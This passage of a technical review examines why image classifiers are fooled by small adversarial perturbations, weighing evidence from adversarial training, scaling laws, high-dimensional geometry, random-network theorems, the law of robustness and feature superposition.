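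Adversarially trained networks did well against the gradient attacks in the same study, but the curriculum network was about twice as accurate under strong impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. It also needed less than a quarter of the computing time.

Milder training pressure to rely on shape has had little effect even on accuracy under ordinary image corruptions. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) penalised a network for responding differently to an image and its blurred copy. Average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 68.3% to 68.6%. They did not test adversarial attacks.

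### How far adversarial training has come

Adversarial training is a better test of the first and third premises, because researchers have measured it at the standard budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% robust accuracy in 2017. The best network in Bunzel's list, a 2024 model, reached 75.28% against AutoAttack, a stronger attack than the 2017 one. Bunzel compiled the list in July 2026 from RobustBench, which had no newer entries at the time.

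Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report almost the same robust accuracy, 74.97%, with higher accuracy on unaltered images, 95.76%. Previous records had come from WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks, because transformers tend to overfit small datasets. Wu and colleagues added 50 million images from a diffusion model that imitates CIFAR-10. In one comparison, they varied the share of generated images in training:

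| Generated images in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| All | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Part of the improvement reflects the transformer's particular need for data. Still, accuracy rose both with and without an attack, which would be surprising if every gain in robustness had to reduce ordinary accuracy. Like the results of Yang and colleagues, this suggests that part of the usual loss in accuracy comes from having too few training examples.

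In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far this can go. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, then fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A, B, α and β are constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and images. Higher-quality generated images lower both B and E.

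Researchers used the formula to choose an efficient combination of network and dataset, which raised the record for robust accuracy from 71.07% to 73.71%. The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

Their largest training run used a little over 10²¹ operations, so this prediction extends the curve by almost nine powers of ten and could be far off. The ceiling is more plausible because it agrees with their small human study, in which some attacked images no longer matched their labels. Excluding those images, the record network's robust accuracy was 79.49%.

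Progress on ImageNet has been faster than Bunzel's list suggests. The highest figure on the list is 62.12%, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, had already reported 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, with 83.9% on unaltered images. They trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To limit computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with one- or two-step attacks, then trained briefly on larger images with three-step attacks. The total computation was still about 15 times that of the previous best network.

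Some of their smaller experiments separate the effects of network size, data and training time. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are vision transformers of increasing size:

| Network | Training images besides standard ImageNet | Unaltered images | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L | None | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-L | 13 million labelled images, same training length | 75.8% | 56.1% |
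| ViT-L | 13 million labelled images, longer training | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L | 400 million captioned images | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 billion captioned images | 83.3% | 68.2% |

More varied data helped slightly even when the length of training stayed the same. As on CIFAR-10, ordinary and robust accuracy rose together.

These results support a weaker version of the first and third premises. Networks that are fairly accurate and fairly robust exist, and adversarial training can produce them. But nobody has found one that matches the best ordinary classifiers and also resists nearly all attacks at the usual budgets. The best results also required far more images than the original datasets contain.

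### Costs, and attacks outside the training budget

Comparing a robust network with the best ordinary classifier exaggerates the accuracy lost by making a network robust if their architectures differ. Bunzel therefore paired robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust networks were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, where the best robust accuracy is only 44.78%.

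Two robust networks are about 0.4 points more accurate than their ordinary counterparts. However, about half of all the pairs match only approximately in architecture, and the ordinary networks in the ImageNet comparisons were trained with older recipes. Given these differences, the two leads are too small to show that a network can be made robust without losing accuracy.

Adversarial training also takes more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training step with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

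Robustness also carries over only partly to other kinds of perturbation. Wang and colleagues tested networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks with two other norms. One was ℓ2 and the other was the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. An ℓ1 budget of 75 is enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white:

| Network | ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | ℓ2 budget 2 | ℓ1 budget 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, a medium-sized transformer | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
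| Best earlier network with results for all three norms | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Largest network of Wang and colleagues | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Larger networks resisted all three attacks better, but the largest still scored about 24 points lower in the ℓ1 column than in the ℓ∞ column. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a similar figure for ten CIFAR-10 networks, whose worst-case gap across norms averaged 23.5 points.

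Adversarial training can also fail against visible changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) retrained ResNet-50s on photographs covered by semi-transparent geometric patterns. The retrained networks generalised to patterns with a different structure, but not to new colours. Six people were over 93% accurate at classifying photographs covered by one of the strongest patterns. Moayeri and colleagues found that ℓ2 adversarial training can even increase reliance on backgrounds.

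The partial protection from adversarial training suggests that it removes the features that one kind of perturbation can reverse and leaves many others in use. If brittleness were a single fault that this training repaired, protection against one attack should extend to the others.

### More data without adversarial training

Ordinary training on larger collections might also teach networks to ignore accidental cues. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 networks that had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often visible alterations, including geometric patterns, noise, added objects and changes of style, made a network misclassify an image it had previously got right. The average failure rate followed

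failure rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

The rate fell by about three percentage points with each tenfold increase in data, from about 36% to 23% over the whole range. Some of this decline may come from network size, because larger datasets tended to be paired with larger networks (correlation 0.59).

The quality of the training data seemed to matter more than the quantity. The largest DINOv2 network, trained on carefully selected images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Versions of SigLIP came close but used about 155 times as many images.

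These tests do not cover small perturbations, and there the benefit of data alone looks poor. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied which images CLIP accepts as examples of a phrase. They started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until CLIP's match with "a photo of a bedroom", for instance, was about twice as strong as real photographs usually achieve. After many repetitions, they measured how many directions the resulting images varied in:

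dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

D is the number of values in an image, and each λ is the variance in one direction. The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and D if the variance is equal in every direction. For CLIP, the result was over 135,000 out of a maximum of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a given scene. A meaningless string of letters gave practically the same result as a real phrase.

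Among 18 networks of varying robustness, those with a lower dimension tended to have higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust networks had a dimension far above that of photographs. The measure depends partly on fragility itself. Each search starts from noise that already varies in every direction, so if a short search is enough to produce the required classification, the dimension will be high almost automatically. The result shows that CLIP was still easy to mislead after web-scale training, but it does not identify the cause.

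### Classifiers built from generative models

Most classifiers learn only to tell classes apart. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like, then picks the class y for which

p(x | y) · p(y)

is largest. The first factor is the probability of the image given the class, and the second is how common the class is. Such a model has to account for the whole image, so it might seem less likely to depend on one convenient cue.

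Learning the whole distribution does not guarantee robustness, though. In the two-Gaussian example based on the model of Ilyas and colleagues, the best classifier is generative, because it compares the probability of a point under each class. It still failed under a small shift in the feature that varied least. If photographs contain features like that, a perfect generative classifier would use them too.

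Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Jaini and colleagues in which a generative classifier, like people, could interpret an ambiguous picture in several ways, depending on its prompt. This similarity doesn't show how the classifier responds to small perturbations. So far, generative models have contributed most clearly to robustness by supplying extra images for adversarial training.

### A forbidden feature may still be real

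Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features whether or not they are real regularities in the data. Similarly, a network trained only on greyscale photographs cannot use the yellow of a lemon, even though lemons really are yellow. Ilyas and colleagues could therefore accept all three premises and still hold that the fragile features come from the photographs.

The reverse experiment has the same limitation. Standard training on images rebuilt from a robust network gave some robustness, so changing the data can help even when the training procedure stays the same. Brittleness may require both fragile patterns in the data and a procedure that rewards using them. If so, removing either would reduce it.

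Accuracy on new photographs can help separate the two readings. If the fragile features that adversarial training rules out were artefacts that predicted nothing outside the training set, a model should lose no accuracy by giving them up. The average losses in Bunzel's comparison count against this, although adversarial training may also reduce accuracy for other reasons. A fairer test would give standard and adversarial training the same architecture, the same billion images and enough computation for both to finish learning. If the two models then reached the same accuracy, the fragile features would be unnecessary, though they could still be real patterns that duplicate what the robust ones provide.

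The faster version of the curriculum is the best evidence that the brittleness is an artefact of training. It made a network both more accurate and less dependent on texture, so at least some of the standard network's reliance on texture brought no benefit on ecoset. It is unknown whether the same is true of the patterns that attacks exploit at 8/255.

Another test would be to take an adversarially trained network and give it further standard training on unaltered images. If robustness fell while accuracy on new photographs rose, the network would probably be learning patterns that are useful but fragile. If robustness fell with no gain in accuracy, the training procedure itself would be the more likely cause. Testing on photographs from different cameras and places would then show whether any gain came from the objects or from peculiarities of the original dataset.

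Researchers could also repeat the shifted-label experiment with perturbations made for a curriculum-trained network. If a new network trained on the perturbed images learned to classify ordinary photographs, the curriculum would have left useful but fragile features in place. If it did not, the remaining weaknesses would look more like flaws of the individual network.

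## Is the brittleness intrinsic to learned representations?

Adversarial examples may persist despite better data and training if they have a more basic cause. One possible cause is the number of input dimensions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, any classifier that makes mistakes may misclassify some point close to almost every image, whatever it has learned. This would affect every imperfect classifier, perhaps including people. Another possible cause is overlap between features, which must occur when a network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. This would affect only systems that store features in this way.

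### Why errors can be close to everything

On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.04 when n is 500. Almost the whole surface therefore lies close to the equator, wherever the poles are placed. This is an example of concentration of measure.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the unit sphere in n dimensions, and its errors form a cap around one pole, the arrangement that keeps them as far as possible from everything else. To cover 1% of the surface, the cap must extend down to a height of about 2.33/√n above the equator. A typical point is then only about 0.10 from an error in 500 dimensions, and about 0.01 in 50,000.

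Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a bound of this kind for a task with two classes, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. Whatever the classifier, the average distance to the nearest error can be no more than about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where p is the accuracy on the inner sphere and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies (2.33 for 99%). The distance grows very slowly as accuracy improves. To double it from 0.10 to 0.21 in 500 dimensions, the error rate has to fall from 1% to about one in 600,000.

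"Adversarial Spheres" describes a ReLU network trained to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack restricted to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Yet this task has a perfect solution. A network with squared units can separate the two spheres with an ellipsoid, and when trained on unlimited data, it did so without any adversarial examples. With a million training points, it got most of the ellipsoid's axes wrong. Its estimated error rate was below one in 10 billion, but it still had adversarial examples. When the researchers started from a perfect solution and continued standard training, adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps, even though the average loss kept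 falling. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that solves the task almost perfectly, with or without an attack, from a modest amount of data. In high dimensions, even a tiny error rate on this task can produce adversarial examples, but the errors are avoidable.

### A theorem for images, and its assumptions

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

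1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the class's highest density, on a scale where a class spread evenly over all possible images has a density of 1. If two classes each fill half of the space evenly, U is 2. At least 87% of images are then vulnerable to perturbations of size up to 0.5, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and at least 99.9% are vulnerable when the limit is 1.

Photographs are much less spread out than this. Restricting each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to 99% of its range multiplies the density by about 26 trillion. With that value of U, the formula guarantees nothing until ε exceeds 2.1, four times the usual budget. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are also strongly correlated, which confines them to a much smaller part of the space. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that a high density is a way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, and that U may even be infinite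 if photographs lie on a low-dimensional surface.

The theorem also counts every change in the classifier's answer, including cases where the correct label has changed too. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes this definition from the one used by Gilmer and colleagues, which requires the new answer to be wrong. If two classes fill the space and touch each other, a small step can turn a real member of one into a real member of the other, and the resulting image is not an adversarial example.

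Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the length of the image, so larger digits are no easier to attack in principle. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's experiment on enlarged digits. But networks with standard training became more fragile as the digits grew, which suggests that the weakness lies in training rather than the number of pixels.

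Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 photographs with digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels. Images in the two sets have almost the same number of input values, 3,072 and 3,136, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to attack, even after adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs.

### Measuring concentration in real images

Gilmer and colleagues tested how far the geometry of MNIST allows a classifier's errors to be from typical images. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors from the 1% of images at one end of the direction in which the digits vary most. The other images were an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from this set. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, about five times smaller than the geometry allows.

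Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues developed a general method for such estimates (*Empirically Measuring Concentration*, 2019). It searches for a set of images that has a given probability and as few other images as possible within the perturbation budget. Prescott, Zhang and Evans improved the search by considering sets on one side of a flat boundary (*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, 2021). For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they found that concentration would allow an imperfect classifier to have a robust accuracy of more than 93%. An earlier estimate was about 82%, and the best real networks reach about 75%. They concluded that concentration is not the main cause of vulnerability on the image collections they tested.

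Their estimate of the limit on robustness may be too generous because it ignores the labels. A classifier's mistakes tend to fall where classes look alike, not on one side of a flat cut through the input space. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that any estimate of the limit must account for labels. Even so, *From Approximation to Emergence* reaches a similar conclusion about the sphere theorem, treating it as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

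The argument is stronger for noisy images, because Gaussian noise spreads evenly in all directions around a photograph, however the photographs themselves are distributed. If a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value, then at least half of the noisy copies must be within 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, of an image it gets wrong. The noise in a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 5.5, so an attacker can cause an error in these copies with a change about 1/24 as long as the noise.

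*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared this kind of prediction with real attacks. In two examples, assuming a flat boundary gave distances of 0.081 and 0.246, while attacks found errors at 0.159 and 0.189. The paper also reports that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 helped mainly by reducing errors in noise. Errors caused by small adversarial perturbations therefore seem closely related to errors in visible noise, but this does not explain why networks fail in noise that doesn't stop people from recognising the image.

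### The objection from human vision

People see the same images as networks and also make mistakes. If high dimension alone meant that nearly every image had a misclassified one close to it, tiny changes should fool people too. But in the experiments with human viewers, perturbations of two pixel levels barely affected their choices.

This objection to the general claim is serious but not conclusive. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's answer, so researchers have designed the perturbations for networks rather than for people. The correct label is also whatever most people say it is, so people as a group have hardly any errors for an attacker to find.

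In *Adversarially Trained Neural Representations Are Already as Robust as Biological Neural Representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues designed image perturbations to change the activity of individual neurons in the visual system of primates. The neurons were about as sensitive as the units of adversarially trained networks.

Recognition can be stable even if single neurons are not, because it draws on many neurons whose disturbances may cancel out. Sensitive units in a network are therefore not enough to explain its wrong answers. The result compares brains with networks trained to resist attacks, so it does not show that brains and standard networks are equally sensitive.

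### Networks that have learned nothing

Even untrained networks can be easy to attack. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) studied fully connected ReLU networks with random weights, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most such networks, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about ‖x‖/√d changes the sign of the output, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is its number of values. Bubeck and colleagues proved the same for two-layer networks in general, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extended the result to deep networks with a wide range of layer widths.

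A linear score shows where this size comes from. Suppose the input has length √d and each of the d random weights has variance 1/d. The score is then typically about 1 or −1, and the weight vector has length about 1. Moving the input a distance of about 1 parallel to the weight vector can therefore reverse the score's sign, and this is only about 1/√d of the input's length. A typical CIFAR-10 image has length about √d/2, so the change needed is, up to a constant factor, about 0.5, which happens to be the usual ℓ2 budget.

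Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a similar result for random convolutional networks. They improve on *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), which required larger perturbations and did not show how to find them. The new argument has three parts:

- The score of a random network is probably no larger than some constant a.
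- The length of its gradient is probably at least some constant C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by no more than C/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3 throughout that region. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the score by at least 4a/3, which is more than a and so reverses the sign. A more technical version of the argument shows that a single step is enough. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how fast they widen, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

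These theorems show that a network can be fragile without first learning fragile patterns from its data. They also support the linear explanation, at least at the start of training, because random networks are almost linear over the relevant distances. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements show that trained networks are much less linear over those distances.

But a random network has no accuracy to lose, and its scores are close to zero compared with those training could produce. Training might move the boundary away from the images, so the theorems don't show that a trained network must be brittle. They also don't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two independent random directions in 3,072 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a perturbation that follows one random network's gradient would hardly affect another.

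### How large a robust network has to be

Networks may also be brittle because they are too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate a network's size to its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. If a network fits noisy training labels more closely than the noise should allow, then, up to logarithmic factors,

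Lipschitz constant ≥ (s/σ) · √(nd/p)

Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of input dimensions and p the number of adjustable weights. The label noise has variance σ², and s is how far the training error falls below σ².

The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of 1 and −1. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L gives nearly the same output almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match a mixture of labels. The probability that it matches all n is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) functions. For at least one of them to fit, p has to be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law, L ≳ √(nd/p).

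CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so nd is about 154 million. If we set s/σ to 1, a network with 50,000 weights must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 55. This minimum falls to about 10 with 1.5 million weights and to 1 with 154 million. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes about d times as many weights as fitting it at all.

The law depends on three assumptions:

1. The weights are not extremely large, and small changes to them make only small changes to the function.
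2. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a strong form of concentration, or are a mixture of groups that do.
3. The labels contain some noise.

The result depends most on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without it the minimum is proportional to √(n/p) and does not depend on d. In the CIFAR-10 example, the minimum for a network with 50,000 weights would then fall from 55 to about 1. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still holds for photographs if d stands for a much smaller effective dimension, but they do not prove this.

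The role of noise is consistent with Nakkiran's finding that memorising wrong labels can make a network fragile. Bubeck and Sellke also note that stopping training early, which protected Nakkiran's network, could keep the law's conclusion from applying.

They estimate from a rough effective dimension that a robust ImageNet network would need 10 to 100 billion weights, whereas the robust networks of the time had between 100 million and a billion. They call the calculation highly speculative. The later success of Wang and colleagues' billion-weight network suggests that size helps, although that network also learned from far more images. Size is not enough by itself, because the law gives only a minimum Lipschitz constant, and a huge network with standard training can still be well above it.

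Lipschitz constants are also an awkward measure for classifiers, since multiplying every class score by ten raises the constant tenfold without changing any predictions. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, instead use the average distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary. Under similar assumptions, they prove that a classifier with about n weights cannot both fit noisy labels and keep this distance large, and that doing so takes about nd weights. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger distances.

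### Features that share dimensions

The superposition account applies to a network's internal space, whatever the dimension of its input. It treats a layer's activity h as a sum of features, each with a strength a and a direction v of length 1. To read feature j, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction:

readout of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum runs over all the other features. If every direction were at right angles to the rest, the sum would be zero, but a layer with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 such directions. If the layer stores more than 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, and the sum is the resulting interference.

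Suppose a layer stores 500 features in 100 dimensions, and 400 of them overlap a target feature by 0.1 each. On an ordinary image, only a few features are active. If three of these 400 are active with a strength of 1, they add at most 0.3 to the target's readout, which the network can cancel with a threshold. Storing features this way, called superposition, is therefore efficient when the features rarely occur together.

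An attacker can push all 400 features by 0.01 each, which uses an ℓ2 budget of √400 × 0.01 = 0.2. This moves the target's readout by 400 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.4, enough to pass the threshold. Using the same budget on the target itself would move its readout by only 0.2. Each change is too small to notice, and the 400 features need not be related to the target.

The best attack on this layer mixes both methods and moves the readout by about 0.45, or √5 times the budget, a modest gain for a layer with five times as many features as dimensions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that the damage builds up because false activity in one layer can perturb the next. If each of ten layers doubled the effect, it would grow about a thousandfold, but a real perturbation is unlikely to be amplified that much at every layer.

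### Evidence from toy models

Gorton and Lewis studied small networks trained to reconstruct 100 input features from 20 hidden units. These networks store more features when the features are active less often, which let the researchers control the amount of superposition. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable to attack. The one clear exception was networks that arranged their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

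They also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the standard network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. But robust networks often resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

Stevinson and colleagues used a classification task in which the correct answer is known even after a perturbation. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the label is the class with the most evidence in total. The network must compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. To raise the score of class k over class j, the best ℓ2 perturbation is proportional to

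Wᵀ (wₖ − wⱼ)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions used to read the two classes. Perturbations found by PGD matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions scored zero. The match is less surprising than it looks, because the network is linear and the formula is simply the gradient that PGD follows. The more informative result is that the network had no adversarial examples when it had as many dimensions as classes. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 75.8% for four classes to 11.1% for eight.

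Overlap between features may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks whose feature arrangements differ only by a rotation have exactly the same best perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tended to be active together and tested 45 pairs of networks. When inputs were independent, networks arranged their features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. Linking the inputs in pairs raised the rate to 33%. A pattern that linked all the classes forced the networks into nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

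Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this work with non-robust features. Elimadi gave a toy network 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at each of four levels of sparsity. At two of those levels, standard training dropped none. On this account, robust training reduces superposition by discarding fragile features, which leaves the network fewer to store.

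However, the design made this outcome likely. At the highest sparsity, the attack's budget was nearly 1, about five times the largest value of a weak feature, so the attack could erase or reverse any weak feature. Dropping these features also added very little to the reconstruction error. The experiment illustrates the proposed mechanism but does little to test whether it operates in image classifiers.

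### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody can yet count the features in a real image network, so superposition has to be measured indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features chosen out of a large set. They trained the autoencoders on ResNet-18s that had learned ImageNet with different ℓ2 budgets. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' activity more accurately. This would be expected if those networks had less superposition, but also if their activity varied in fewer directions, whether or not the features overlapped less.

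PGD attacks increased the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351. This increase is equally consistent with an attack that works through many features at once and with one that adds many faint but genuine patterns of another class.

Stevinson and colleagues could control overlap more directly. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final layer of a vision transformer and varied its width on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they calculated how far the overlap between class directions predicted its side effects on classes other than the original and the new one. The fourth column gives the correlation between prediction and result:

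| Width of the narrow layer | Accuracy on unaltered images | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with predicted side effects | Accuracy under attack at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 0.61 | 0.89 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 0.43 | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 0.23 | 0.59 | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 13.8% |

Overlap between classes shapes what an attack does when the layer is very narrow. But widening the layer removed most of the overlap and left the network almost as easy to fool. Stevinson and colleagues cite the steady low accuracy under attack as evidence that reduced capacity is not the cause of the vulnerability. That result is equally hard to reconcile with the idea that overlap in this layer is the cause, because reducing the overlap should then have made the network much more robust. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did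 not control.

They also found that ordinary networks can develop the same condition without an inserted layer. Stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the effective dimension of a 384-dimensional layer from 29 to 6, and the correlation with the predicted side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The evidence on transfer is weaker for photographs. Networks trained from different random starting points had similar patterns of overlap between classes, but the transfer rates of 5% to 98% come only from the toy task. When the researchers started from a transformer pretrained on millions of images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 approached 100% and the shared pattern disappeared. The classes were about equally far apart, in an order that varied between networks. Overlap between classes in the final layer therefore seems unlikely to explain transfer between highly accurate networks.

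### If most neurons have one job

Part of the original evidence for superposition was that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Two recent studies cast doubt on how common this is. "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if positive and negative activity count separately. "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

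These findings weaken the claim that superposition is everywhere, and with it Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They do not refute the mechanism, because a neuron can have one clear meaning and still share output dimensions with other neurons. In the vision transformer that Stevinson and colleagues used, each block has 1,536 neurons that write to a 384-dimensional space, so at most 384 of them can write in directions at right angles to one another.

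The superposition account also predicts little interference on ordinary inputs, so a neuron that rarely mixes concepts in normal use could still do so under attack. Cammarata's estimate also concerns a language model, not an image classifier. A more direct test would be to find single-purpose neurons in an image network and measure whether adversarial perturbations activate them when their usual patterns are absent.

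### A rival to the data account, or part of it

The features account of Ilyas and colleagues concerns which patterns in photographs predict the label, while superposition concerns how a network stores those patterns, so both can be true of the same network. They describe different weaknesses. Storing a faint pattern in its own dimension does not protect it from a perturbation that can reverse it in the pixels. If a pattern is strong but its readout picks up interference, an attacker can change the readout and leave the pattern almost intact. This second weakness resembles Goh's containments, which mix a robust feature with something unrelated.

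Superposition alone does not easily explain the results of the experiment that trained networks on perturbed images with shifted labels. A perturbation that raises the "cat" score through slight traces of ships and horses would teach a new network little about real cats, unless those traces also occur in photographs of cats. Gorton and Lewis reply that the traces are combinations of features that are useful in themselves. But combinations that help a new network classify ordinary photographs must also predict the label in the data, as the features account holds.

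Superposition is most useful for explaining the weaknesses that the features account does not cover, such as those that Nakkiran's perturbations exploited in a single network. Interference between features would produce such weaknesses if each network arranged its features differently. Interference could also explain why some attacks transfer better than others, if networks that learn from similar data arrange their features similarly.

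Superposition is therefore better seen as adding to the data account than as competing with it, and nobody knows how much of the brittleness in real classifiers it causes. Elimadi's explanation even allows that, in robust networks, lower superposition is a side effect of adversarial training, which would remove fragile features because attacks can reverse them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to reduce overlap throughout an image classifier while it kept using the same features, and then measure its robust accuracy. The closest anyone has come is widening one layer, which made almost no difference.
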